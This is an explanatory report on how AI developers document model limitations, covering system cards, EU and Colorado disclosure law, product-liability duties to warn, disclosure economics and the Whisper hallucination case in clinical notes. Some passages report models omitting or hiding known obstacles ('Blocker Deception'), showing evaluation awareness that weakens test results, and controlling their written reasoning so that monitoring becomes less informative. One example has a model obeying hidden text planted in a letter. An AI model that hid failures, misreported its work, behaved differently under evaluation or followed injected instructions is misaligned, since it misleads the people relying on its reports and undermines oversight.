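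The zeros are harder to interpret, because the post does not give the number of trials. By the rule of three, zero failures in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The drop from 48.2% to zero in the hacking test is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but the drop from 0.29% to zero could be chance. One failure in about 340 trials would give 0.29%, so Sol's test had at least roughly that many. If both Sol's and Astra's tests had about 340 trials, the results differ by a single failure, which is no evidence of improvement. If OpenAI ran 50,000 trials, the drop is good evidence of improvement.

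Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised its alignment section. It clarified which tests it had built after training and how the hacking test related to training. It also expanded the limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the remaining failures, the signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. This is a good general explanation of what a zero means, but it appears in the card, and a reader of the launch post would see only the 0%.

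OpenAI uses similar wording about Astra's written reasoning, saying it has "not seen evidence" that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text. This is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's search would have found such reasoning. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Both changes make a search of that reasoning less informative. OpenAI says it investigated this extensively and takes the trend seriously.

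An integrator also has to notice when a figure changes. In late September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a group of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A hospital supplier that saved the card on launch day would still have the wrong scores. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests and put new results in an appendix. It warns that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, because its tests and grading change. The performance scores in the launch post are the best achieved at any effort setting, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

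### A caveat that came with a remedy

In November 2026, OpenAI told customers in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its newest models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI also reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

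This could easily happen with claim letters. Suppose a letter has three pages and the scanner drops the last one, which has the final repair bill. The model finds an estimate on page two and returns that amount with no warning that a page is missing. The figure looks plausible to the claims handler, who would have checked the original letter if the output had included a warning.

In its warning, OpenAI names a particular behaviour, gives an example, compares the new models with one that customers already use, and suggests something to try. It doesn't say how often the model will fail to mention a missing page, or whether the remedy will work in the insurer's own software. OpenAI added its instructions to Codex, but an integrator that uses the model through the programming interface writes its own. The footnotes to the GPT-6 Astra launch post link to the standing instructions that Codex gives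 that model, so an integrator at least has an example to adapt.

The software team could settle the matter for its own letters in a few days:

1. Take 200 old letters with a known amount and remove the page that contains it.
2. Run them through the model with the team's usual instructions, and count the answers that do not mention a missing page.
3. Add an instruction to list anything missing or unreadable before giving an amount, then run the same letters again.

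Suppose the model fails to report the missing page in 30 letters the first time and in 8 the second. The rates are 15% and 4%, and their 95% confidence intervals (about 11% to 21% and 2% to 8%) do not overlap. If 500 letters a month arrive with a page missing, the instruction would reduce the unreported cases from about 75 to 20. To catch the rest without relying on the model's report, the team could have the scanner count the pages and compare the total with the page numbers printed on the letter.

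The insurer can test OpenAI's warning itself, using some old letters and a few days of staff time. It cannot test Anthropic's "low" rating, which METR needed confidential evidence to examine and still doubted afterwards. Developers cannot make every unknown this easy to check. But a warning about a specific behaviour will be more useful to an integrator than an overall grade, even when the developer does not know how common the behaviour will be in the integrator's product.

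The warning changed as others repeated it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the title "Blocker Deception", while its summary, as Mowshowitz relays it, has the milder "more likely to omit known obstacles". The New Stack, a technology news site, reported that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026) repeated this in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* and pointed out that the headline leaves out what Astra is compared with. "Twice as likely" is also of little use without a starting rate. For the 500 incomplete letters, doubling a rate of 1% adds 5 silent failures a month, while doubling a rate of 20% adds 100. Owen still gave readers sound advice, which was to check an agent's report that it has finished by running the tests themselves and reading the changes.

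The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is "about the same on most alignment tests" as its predecessor also needs careful reading. Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness, so equal scores may be weaker evidence that the two models behave equally in real use. Mowshowitz goes further. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether he is right, but an integrator has less reason to relax its own checks than "about the same" would suggest.

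### Model cards on open platforms

Most models do not come with a document like these. On Hugging Face, anyone can upload a model and write its card, and many people write little. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from the site. Card writers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty.

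An author who trained a model necessarily knows something about its training, but somebody has to look for the model's limitations before the author can write about them.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. The new cards were associated with a moderate increase in weekly downloads. This gives developers a selfish reason to document their models, but it is weak evidence that cards make anyone safer. People who download a model may not have read the section on limitations, let alone changed a product because of it. A card could also raise downloads by making a model look more professional.

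Large companies also leave gaps in what they disclose. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers' disclosures out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so it does not prove that any one developer became more secretive. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do.

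The companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release, including the effects of that use. An integrator would especially want the information on use. If forty other companies already process scanned letters with the same model, some may have complained about the failure that the insurer is about to discover. The insurer cannot tell whether the developer never collected those complaints or collected them and kept them private.

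### Why authors leave limitations out

In their interviews, Tang and colleagues heard doubts about what to measure and who should report it. These doubts can leave a section blank even when the author means well.

Someone who fine-tunes an open model to summarise letters and uploads the result may suspect that it sometimes leaves out a condition, such as "only if the roof is replaced by March". To report how often this happens, she would have to decide which conditions a good summary must contain, and two careful readers might disagree. She may also not know whether the fault came from the original model or from her own training. If it came from the original, she could reasonably expect its developer to document it, but that developer has never seen her version and could just as reasonably expect her to do so.

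She may then write nothing, because a number seems unjustified and a vague warning seems useless. An empty section is worse for the integrator than either, because it could mean that she tested the model and found no problems, that she never tested it, or that she thought somebody else would describe the problems. The software team might treat the model quite differently in each case. Even without measurements, she could have written that she had seen the model drop conditions, had not counted how often, and had tried it only on typed letters in English.

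## What does the law require developers to disclose, and what discourages them?

The author who left the limitations section of her summarising model blank probably broke no law. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on what a developer must tell an integrator, but it exempts developers who publish a model and its weights under a free and open licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, is not exempt.

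### The EU's minimum list

The current wording of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers to give integrators documentation that provides a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Developers may protect their trade secrets. The documentation must also contain at least the items listed in an annex to the Act, which are much less demanding than the general duty.

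The European Commission's *Annex XII* gives the full list of required disclosures. A developer has to describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture and size, the format and maximum length of its inputs, its licence, and how to connect it to other software. The developer also has to give the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. The list has no entry for test results, failure modes or the developer's confidence in any of its statements, so the insurer's supplier could complete every item without running the model on a letter.

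Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document their testing process and results for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Both can ask to see the results, but integrators have no matching right.

The list is a minimum, so a developer that completes it could still break the general duty if its customers cannot understand the model's limitations. But the Act does not define "good understanding", and a cautious legal department will find it easier to complete a list than to interpret that phrase.

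Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a documentation form with boxes that mark who receives each item. The selection below shows how the form divides information between regulators and integrators.

| Item in the form | Regulators | Integrators |
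|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of training and test data | Yes | Yes |
| Subject areas, regions and languages that the data cover | Yes | No |
| Efforts to detect bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main choices in training | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | No |

The insurer's software team might learn from the third row whether the developer's test data included any insurance letters. The row on uses doesn't require the developer to name a use to avoid. The developer may list either the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits, so it can write only "translation, data analysis, customer support".

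The form has one place for developers to state what they do not know. If a developer cannot estimate the energy it used because a hardware or computing supplier has not provided the figures, it should disclose what type of information it lacks. The drafters therefore had a workable way to ask developers what they do not know, but they used it only for energy, and the answers go to regulators.

### Requests, complaints and enforcement

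An integrator can ask for more than the form contains. Developers that signed the code promise to supply any further information an integrator needs to understand the capabilities and limitations that matter for its product. They must answer within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional, and may still withhold trade secrets. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a form for such requests, and Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* serves the same purpose.

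The insurer might qualify even though it works in pounds. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (第一财经, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the Act also covers companies outside the EU when organisations inside it use their systems' output. A British insurer with an office in Dublin could therefore be covered. Companies that build a model into a system have the right to ask, but a firm that only buys a finished product would have to go through its supplier.

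If the software team asks "What are the model's limitations?", it will probably receive a link to the system card. It would learn more by asking whether the developer has tested the model on scanned handwriting and, if so, on how many pages and with what error rate. The code requires developers to provide information but not to run new tests, so the truthful answer may be "we have not tested this". That answer would still be useful, because the team would know it had to run the trial itself.

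An integrator that gets no proper answer can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the complaint to explain why the company qualifies and to include enough information to assess the alleged breach. The company must identify itself, though the Commission handles complaints confidentially. A complaint based on a dated request that the developer ignored would be stronger than a general objection that the documentation is vague, since the minimum list requires so little.

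These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and developers can be fined just for refusing an information request.

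Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention documentation for integrators. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the regulator, concludes that the AI Office expects them to have drafted the required documents by now, but this does not mean it will check whether an integrator could understand a model from those documents.

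The EU has also postponed the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The supplier of a high-risk system will then have to tell its users how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. Article 53 requires developers to give integrators the information they need to meet their own duties under the Act. Until the high-risk rules apply, though, a company that builds a CV-sorting tool can't cite a duty to state the tool's accuracy when it asks the developer for test results. The insurer may have to wait even longer, because the high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not household repair claims.

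### Colorado's duty to disclose known limitations

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its duties for developers took effect. The new act covers technology that influences important decisions about people, including insurance decisions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers technical documentation from 1 January 2027. The documentation must cover intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use and human review. Developers must also notify deployers of material updates. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company that can correct a violation gets 60 days to do so before facing enforcement.

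The duty extends only to what a developer knows. If the developer of a claims model has noticed that the model misreads handwriting, it must tell its customers. If it has never tested the model on handwriting, it has no known limitation to report, and the act doesn't require it to find out. The repealed law required somewhat more. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, developers had to provide documentation on foreseeable uses and report newly discovered risks of discrimination to the attorney general and deployers within 90 days.

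Developers of general-purpose models may not have to disclose anything. The law firm Lathrop GPM lists an exclusion for companies whose component is used, without their knowledge, in a system the law covers. A developer that sells access to thousands of companies often does not know what each one builds, and this exclusion gives it a reason not to ask. An insurer in Denver could address this by stating in its contract with the developer how it will use the model.

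The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it in early May, also requires a developer that withholds information from a deployer to notify the deployer that it has done so. The deployer still does not get the information, but it learns that it exists.

The start date is less than a month away but still somewhat uncertain. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April over the earlier law, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the new one. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended, but did not make clear whether that applied to the new act. The attorney general's draft rules kept the January date. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that companies would see the final rules only shortly before then, and asked for at least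 twelve more months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that does not bind future decisions.

### A federal rule that ends in December

American hospitals have a right to more specific information than either of these laws provides, but they are about to lose it. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks and limits, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

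The federal health department's technology office proposed withdrawing these requirements in December 2025 and made the withdrawal final on 26 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, presents the change as one of several that reduce the burden on developers. The office removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it kept the AI change, and the source attributes will no longer be required from 28 December.

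Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the documents while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already deal with the safety of algorithms. A large majority of commenters opposed the proposal, and some said the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and approve such tools. If they are right, the office measured use by the wrong group, since a purchasing committee might reject a tool because of a validation report that a doctor on a night shift has no time to read. The office's evidence does not establish how often committees did so.

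Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group could probably insist on all 31, while a rural clinic might have to accept whatever the seller offers. The post also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool. It cites a Medicare trial of AI in approving treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Their decisions revealed a limitation that a description of the tool's design might not have.

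### The duty to warn

A developer may also have to compensate people for harm that a warning would have prevented, even if no statute required one. In American law, a product can be defective because its seller failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of court decisions, treats a product as defective in this way if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

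Sellers cannot escape this duty by remaining ignorant. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which required them to keep up with research and test their products. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a developer might be liable for a failure that a reasonable test would have revealed. That would go further than Colorado's duty to report known limitations.

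The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply a similar standard to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Developers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so never having tested a model on handwriting would be a poor defence if a competent tester could have done so in an afternoon.

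Neither set of rules would help the insurer much with wrong payments. Product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, and usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law. If the model added £9,000 to a payment, the insurer would have to rely on its contract with the developer. The duty to warn matters more to a company building a tool to summarise medical records, because omitting an allergy could injure a patient. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, so such a case would be hard to predict.

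The model's developer has no contact with that patient. Courts have long dealt with similar cases, where a supplier sells a chemical or raw material to a manufacturer whose workers or customers are then harmed. Courts do not always require the supplier to warn everyone. Under an earlier *Restatement*, from 1965, the supplier's duty depends on how dangerous the product is, how reliable the intermediary is, and how hard it would be to reach users directly. The rule that drug makers may usually warn the doctor rather than the patient rests on similar reasoning.

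The California Supreme Court stated the conditions in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), another asbestos case. The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or know that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. It must also have good reason to rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. The buyer, Johns-Manville, knew a great deal about asbestos, but that was not enough, because the evidence did not establish that it knew how much more dangerous the supplier's type was.

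By analogy, a developer could not excuse its silence by saying that every software company knows that language models make mistakes. The maker of the medical tool may know that without knowing that this model omits allergies when a record exceeds 50 pages. If the developer warns the toolmaker about this flaw, and has reason to think the toolmaker will act on the warning, the developer has probably done enough. If the developer doesn't know about the flaw either, it has no specific danger to disclose, and the dispute is about whether it should have tested long records.

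### Why sellers might disclose without a law

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers would disclose what they know about their products even if no law required it, because buyers would treat silence as bad news. Suppose many developers sell models for reading claim letters, with error rates spread evenly from 0% to 10%. Each developer knows its own rate and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie.

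1. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume the average, 5%. Developers with rates below 5% can do better by publishing them, so they do.
2. Buyers now know that the silent developers have rates from 5% to 10%, and assume 7.5%. Developers with rates between 5% and 7.5% then publish theirs too.
3. Buyers raise their estimate for the remaining developers to 8.75%, and the process continues until only a developer with the worst possible rate has no reason to publish.

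Grossman applied similar reasoning to warranties. A developer that knew its model's error rate was 2% could offer to pay for any errors above that rate, and buyers would wonder why its rivals made no such offer. Such a warranty is harder to offer for a model than for a washing machine, because the model's error rate also depends on the insurer's scanner and instructions, which the developer does not control.

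The argument depends on buyers being sure that the seller has the information. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye examined the case where some sellers have no information and cannot prove it. Buyers then cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding something or has nothing to report, so a seller with bad results can benefit from staying silent.

The claims models show how much this matters. Let u be the share of developers that do not know their error rate. Each informed developer publishes its rate if it is lower than the rate buyers assume for silent developers, and stays silent otherwise. With rates spread evenly from 0% to 10%, the dividing line is

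10% / (1 + √u)

Suppose there are 100 developers and 25 of them have never measured their rate, so u is 0.25 and the dividing line is about 6.7%. The rates of those 25 average 5%. Of the 75 developers who have measured theirs, the 25 with rates above 6.7% stay silent, and their rates average about 8.3%. Buyers therefore see 50 silent developers whose rates average about 6.7%, so a developer who knows its rate is 6.7% gains nothing by disclosing it.

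| Developers that do not know their rate | Rate above which informed developers stay silent | Informed developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | None |
| 4% | 8.3% | 17% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 33% |
| 64% | 5.6% | 44% |

If only one developer in 25 has not measured its rate, that is enough to let a sixth of the others hide theirs. For general-purpose models, the share of developers that have not measured the rate for a particular use is probably high, because no developer can test its model on every customer's documents. An insurer that finds nothing about handwriting in a system card therefore cannot tell whether the developer has bad results.

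Both arguments also assume that buyers think carefully about what sellers leave out, and the evidence is that many do not. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in a 2021 paper. One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it, and another had to guess it. The first player tended to hide low numbers, and the second guessed too high when the number was hidden. Alan Mathios had found something similar with salad dressings in American shops. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat dressings carried them and most of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest lost sales once the law required labels on all dressings. Company purchasing teams may be more suspicious than shoppers, but they also have less to go on, because there is no standard measure of a model's reliability like grams of fat.

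Dye's result suggests that the law should require developers to list the tests they have run and let an outsider check the list. If developers that had not run a test could prove it, buyers could assume the worst about any others that stayed silent, which would restore the pressure to disclose. The list would provide much of that proof. EU regulators can already ask for an account of the testing process, and extending that right to integrators would not require developers to learn anything new.

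A rule that covers only known problems can discourage developers from looking for them. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose test results can make a seller less willing to test. If buyers trust that the law forces sellers to reveal what they know, they will assume that a silent seller doesn't know of any problems, instead of assuming the worst. A seller that expects poor results may then prefer not to test. Colorado's law creates this incentive, although liability for what a developer should have known would reduce it.

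### Competition, liability and misuse

Competition encourages disclosure when buyers can compare models on the same test. If every developer tested its model on the same 1,000 handwritten letters, one with a 2% error rate would want customers to know. Without a common test, the first developer to publish that figure may lose customers to a rival that has published nothing, or to one that reports 1% on an easier set of letters. Staying silent does not seem to hurt developers much at present, since IBM and Midjourney both remain in business despite their very different scores on the transparency index described earlier. Tests by outsiders, such as the nonprofit that put the same voting questions to seven chatbots, can weaken the incentive to stay silent, because a developer then gains little by withholding its own result.

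Liability can encourage or discourage warnings. A developer that warns of a danger has a better defence if someone is hurt. But if engineers record in March that the model omits allergies, and the developer releases it unchanged in April, that record is evidence against the developer. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less down, or to avoid a test whose result would require an expensive repair. The *Borel* standard makes that advice risky, but only for failures that a court would later think the developer should have looked for. It is hard to foresee which failures those would be when a general-purpose model is put to unusual uses.

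The risk of misuse is a better reason for secrecy, though it applies to fewer limitations. If a developer announces that its model obeys instructions in pale grey text, dishonest claimants can add such text to their letters. Security researchers usually tell the affected company first and publish once it has fixed the flaw. On its page for AI Act requests, OpenAI refers people who find such flaws to its own policy for this kind of disclosure. A developer can likewise warn integrators in confidence, although a warning to 10,000 customers will not stay secret for long.

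Most errors in handwriting or in adding up a bill are accidental, and describing them gives an attacker little help. Some limitations are harder to classify. If claimants learn that the model does not report missing pages, one whose final bill was lower than the estimate might leave out the last page on purpose. The insurer would still rather know, because it could then count the pages instead of hoping that no claimant discovers the weakness by trial and error.

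### Disclaimers that apply to every model

A developer worried about lawsuits, rivals and attackers can write something like "AI can make mistakes, so check important information". This warning reveals no test results, costs nothing to publish and is always true. But in Grossman's and Milgrom's terms, it gives buyers no information, because a developer whose model has an error rate of 0.1% and one whose model has a rate of 10% can both publish it.

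Such a sentence also gives limited legal protection, because a court may ask whether a warning conveyed the particular danger that caused the harm. Developers might respond by listing every danger they can imagine. But in *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a case about burns from propane, an American appeals court explained that each additional warning takes the reader more time and makes the others less prominent. Including the warning about missing pages in a list of 200 possible failures could be almost as ineffective as omitting it.

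A vague disclaimer would create extra work for the insurer's staff. If claims handlers took two minutes to check each amount against the letter, following the disclaimer's advice for all 20,000 letters would take about 667 hours a month. Suppose the developer wrote instead that it had measured a 2% error rate on typed letters and had not tested handwriting. If the insurer could tolerate a 2% error rate, its handlers could check only the handwritten letters, a third of the total, which would take about 222 hours a month.

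## What do integrators do with developers' warnings?

The insurer would save those 445 hours a month only if somebody read the more specific warning and reorganised the handlers' work around it. Researchers have rarely been able to observe integrators deciding whether to act on a warning. The best-documented case involves Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022 with a warning that it could transcribe words nobody had spoken. Two years later, tens of thousands of clinicians were using a product based on it to write up patients' visits.

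### What OpenAI warned of

OpenAI's warning was public from the start, and the technology news site The Decoder repeated it when it reported the launch. The model card for a later version, Hugging Face's *Whisper*, combines text from OpenAI's original card with additions by Hugging Face. It warns that Whisper may produce text that is not in the recording, probably because the model predicts the next word while it transcribes. It urges integrators to test the model thoroughly in their own setting first, and recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts".

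This warning is much better than "AI can make mistakes", because it names a failure mode, suggests a cause and recommends a test. But it doesn't say how often the failure happens. It says the problem may be worse in languages with less training data, but doesn't mention long pauses, which later research linked to invented text. It also leaves integrators to work out whether a clinical note counts as decision-making, which is unclear because the next doctor will base new decisions on a note that only records what the last one decided.

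How strict the warning was depended on how an integrator obtained the model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that its policies prohibit some high-stakes uses of Whisper through OpenAI's programming interface. For people who download the model, OpenAI only recommends against such uses. Hint Health, which makes software for doctors, added Whisper through the interface in 2023. Another company, Nabla, trained its own version from the downloadable model.

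OpenAI's warning also became weaker as others repeated it. The *openai-whisper-large* entry in Microsoft's model catalogue advises that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains", and IT Brew, a trade publication, attributed similar wording to OpenAI. A hospital supplier could comply with Microsoft's version by adding a few checks, but it would have to choose another model to follow OpenAI's original warning.

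### How Whisper reached hospitals

Nabla makes an assistant that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Lebrun (2025) recalls in *$70M Series C* that the company first ran its own online clinic with 50 doctors to find out what they needed, and opened the assistant to outside doctors in early 2023.

Nabla explained its choice of Whisper in *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023). It had compared Whisper with four commercial services. On everyday English sentences, Whisper had a word error rate of 11.4%, against 12.1% for Microsoft's Azure, the best of the four. Whisper missed 26.7% of English medical terms, while Azure missed 21.9%. Nabla then trained Whisper further on about 1,300 hours of French and English recordings, which cut the share of English medical terms it missed to 19.6%.

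Nabla had thus followed the model card's advice to test Whisper in its own setting. But its published tests were poorly suited to finding the failure that the card named. The company defined its medical measure as

error rate = 1 − (medical terms transcribed correctly / medical terms spoken)

Suppose a doctor mentions two drugs, and the model transcribes both correctly but adds a third that nobody mentioned. The error rate is still 1 − 2/2 = 0. The word error rate does count added words, but it averages them over all the transcripts. If a model doubled the length of 1.4% of its transcripts with invented text, its word error rate would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points. Nabla mentions neither invented text nor OpenAI's warning in its post, although it may have run other tests that it did not publish.

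### How often Whisper invented text

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside measurement of invented text in Whisper's transcripts. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 speech clips, averaging 10 seconds, through Whisper. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group did not. Invented text usually changes from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed each clip twice and checked by hand those whose transcripts differed and contained extra words.

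They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a line about dipping sticks in egg wash. About 38% of the faulty transcripts contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, an illness nobody had mentioned or a false web address. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and long pauses seemed to contribute. The true rates were probably higher, because the method misses invented text that came out the same both times.

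In December 2023, after OpenAI updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. An integrator that had downloaded an earlier version would not have received that improvement automatically.

Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, brought the problem to public attention on 26 October 2024. In this investigation for the Associated Press, they reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Schellmann was also an author of the study of 13,140 clips, so the two are not independent. The article cited the 187 clips without mentioning the December result, and added counts from other people who had used Whisper:

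| Who counted | What they counted | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Clips averaging 10 seconds | 1.4% |
| A University of Michigan researcher | Transcripts of public meetings | 8 in 10 |
| A machine learning engineer | More than 100 hours of transcripts | About half |
| A software developer | 26,000 transcripts | Nearly all |

These figures look contradictory, but much of the difference could come from the length of the recordings. If each 10-second clip has an independent 1.4% chance of containing an invention, a 15-minute recording, which is 90 clips long, has a chance of

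1 − 0.986⁹⁰ ≈ 72%

For an hour of audio, the chance of at least one invention is above 99%. Real recordings would not follow this formula exactly, because inventions cluster around pauses. But an integrator who read that Whisper invents text "about 1% of the time" might expect a problem in one consultation out of a hundred, when most consultations could contain one.

None of these people measured Nabla's tool. *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health companies, cautioned that a product built on Whisper with further training does not necessarily have Whisper's flaws.

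### Nabla's safeguards

Nabla replied two days after the AP's report. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau wrote that Whisper's "well-documented limitations" were exactly why the company had spent three years and $5 million training its own model on 7,000 hours of medical audio. Whisper did not exist three years before that reply, so its limitations can't have motivated the whole effort. In 2023 Nabla had given a different reason, that existing services garbled drug names and diagnoses.

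Raison and Humeau also described several safeguards. The tool drafts a note rather than copying the transcript into the patient's record. It then splits the note into single facts and has a language model check each one against the transcript and other information about the patient. This should catch anything invented in the note-writing step. It is much less likely to catch something the speech model invented, because a drug that appears in the transcript will look well supported even if nobody said it.

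The clinician who saw the patient then reviews the note, usually soon after the visit. That check does not depend on the transcript, so it could catch either kind of error. How well it works depends on how carefully a busy doctor reads, which Nabla did not report. Nabla also counts clinicians' corrections and calls this a precise measure of real-world performance. But the count leaves out the errors that clinicians miss, so if they caught half of the inventions, Nabla would record half the true rate.

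Nabla erases recordings by default to protect patients' privacy, so nobody can go back and check what was said in most visits. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the AP, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Raison and Humeau answered that storing every recording would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians can keep the audio of a visit if their employer allows it and the patient agrees.

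On 30 October Nabla (2024) reported that it had run the 187 clips on which Whisper invented text through its own model. Reviewers checked the output three times and found no inventions. This is good evidence that the model does not repeat Whisper's known failures, but it doesn't provide a failure rate, because Koenecke and colleagues had selected the clips because Whisper failed on them. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies also invented nothing on these clips. Even if the clips had been a random sample of medical visits, a true rate of up to 1.6% per clip would still be possible by the rule of three.

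Nabla could have learned more from the recordings it was allowed to keep. If it had compared 600 drafted notes with the audio and found no invented content, it could have estimated that fewer than about 0.5% of notes contain any, at least for patients and clinicians who agree to recording.

### Was the warning ignored?

By October 2024, Nabla officials had told the AP that they knew Whisper could invent text and were working to reduce the problem. It is unknown whether anyone at Nabla had read the model card when the company chose Whisper. The 2023 post does not mention the card's warnings, but this is only weak evidence that nobody had read it, since companies seldom discuss a supplier's warnings in marketing material.

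In its public replies, Nabla argued that its own training and checks had dealt with the problem. The record therefore best supports the view that Nabla knew of the warning and answered it with safeguards, at least by the time reporters asked. Nabla may instead have decided that the warning did not apply, because its tool writes notes and leaves decisions to doctors. That would be a reasonable reading of "decision-making contexts", but the company did not make this argument publicly. Establishing whether the warning prompted any of the safeguards would require dated internal documents, and measuring how well they work would require a comparison with recordings.

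Even less is known about the hospitals. They bought a finished product from Nabla, while OpenAI addressed its card to people who download the model. A hospital might have relied on Nabla to read the card, as the insurer might rely on the maker of its scanning software.

Once reporters asked, OpenAI could point to its model card, and Nabla could point out that clinicians must review every note. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, by Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, reports on interviews with 19 legal and civil society experts in 2023. Some feared this outcome, in which documents such as model cards pass the duty of responsible use from technology companies to the people at the end of the chain.

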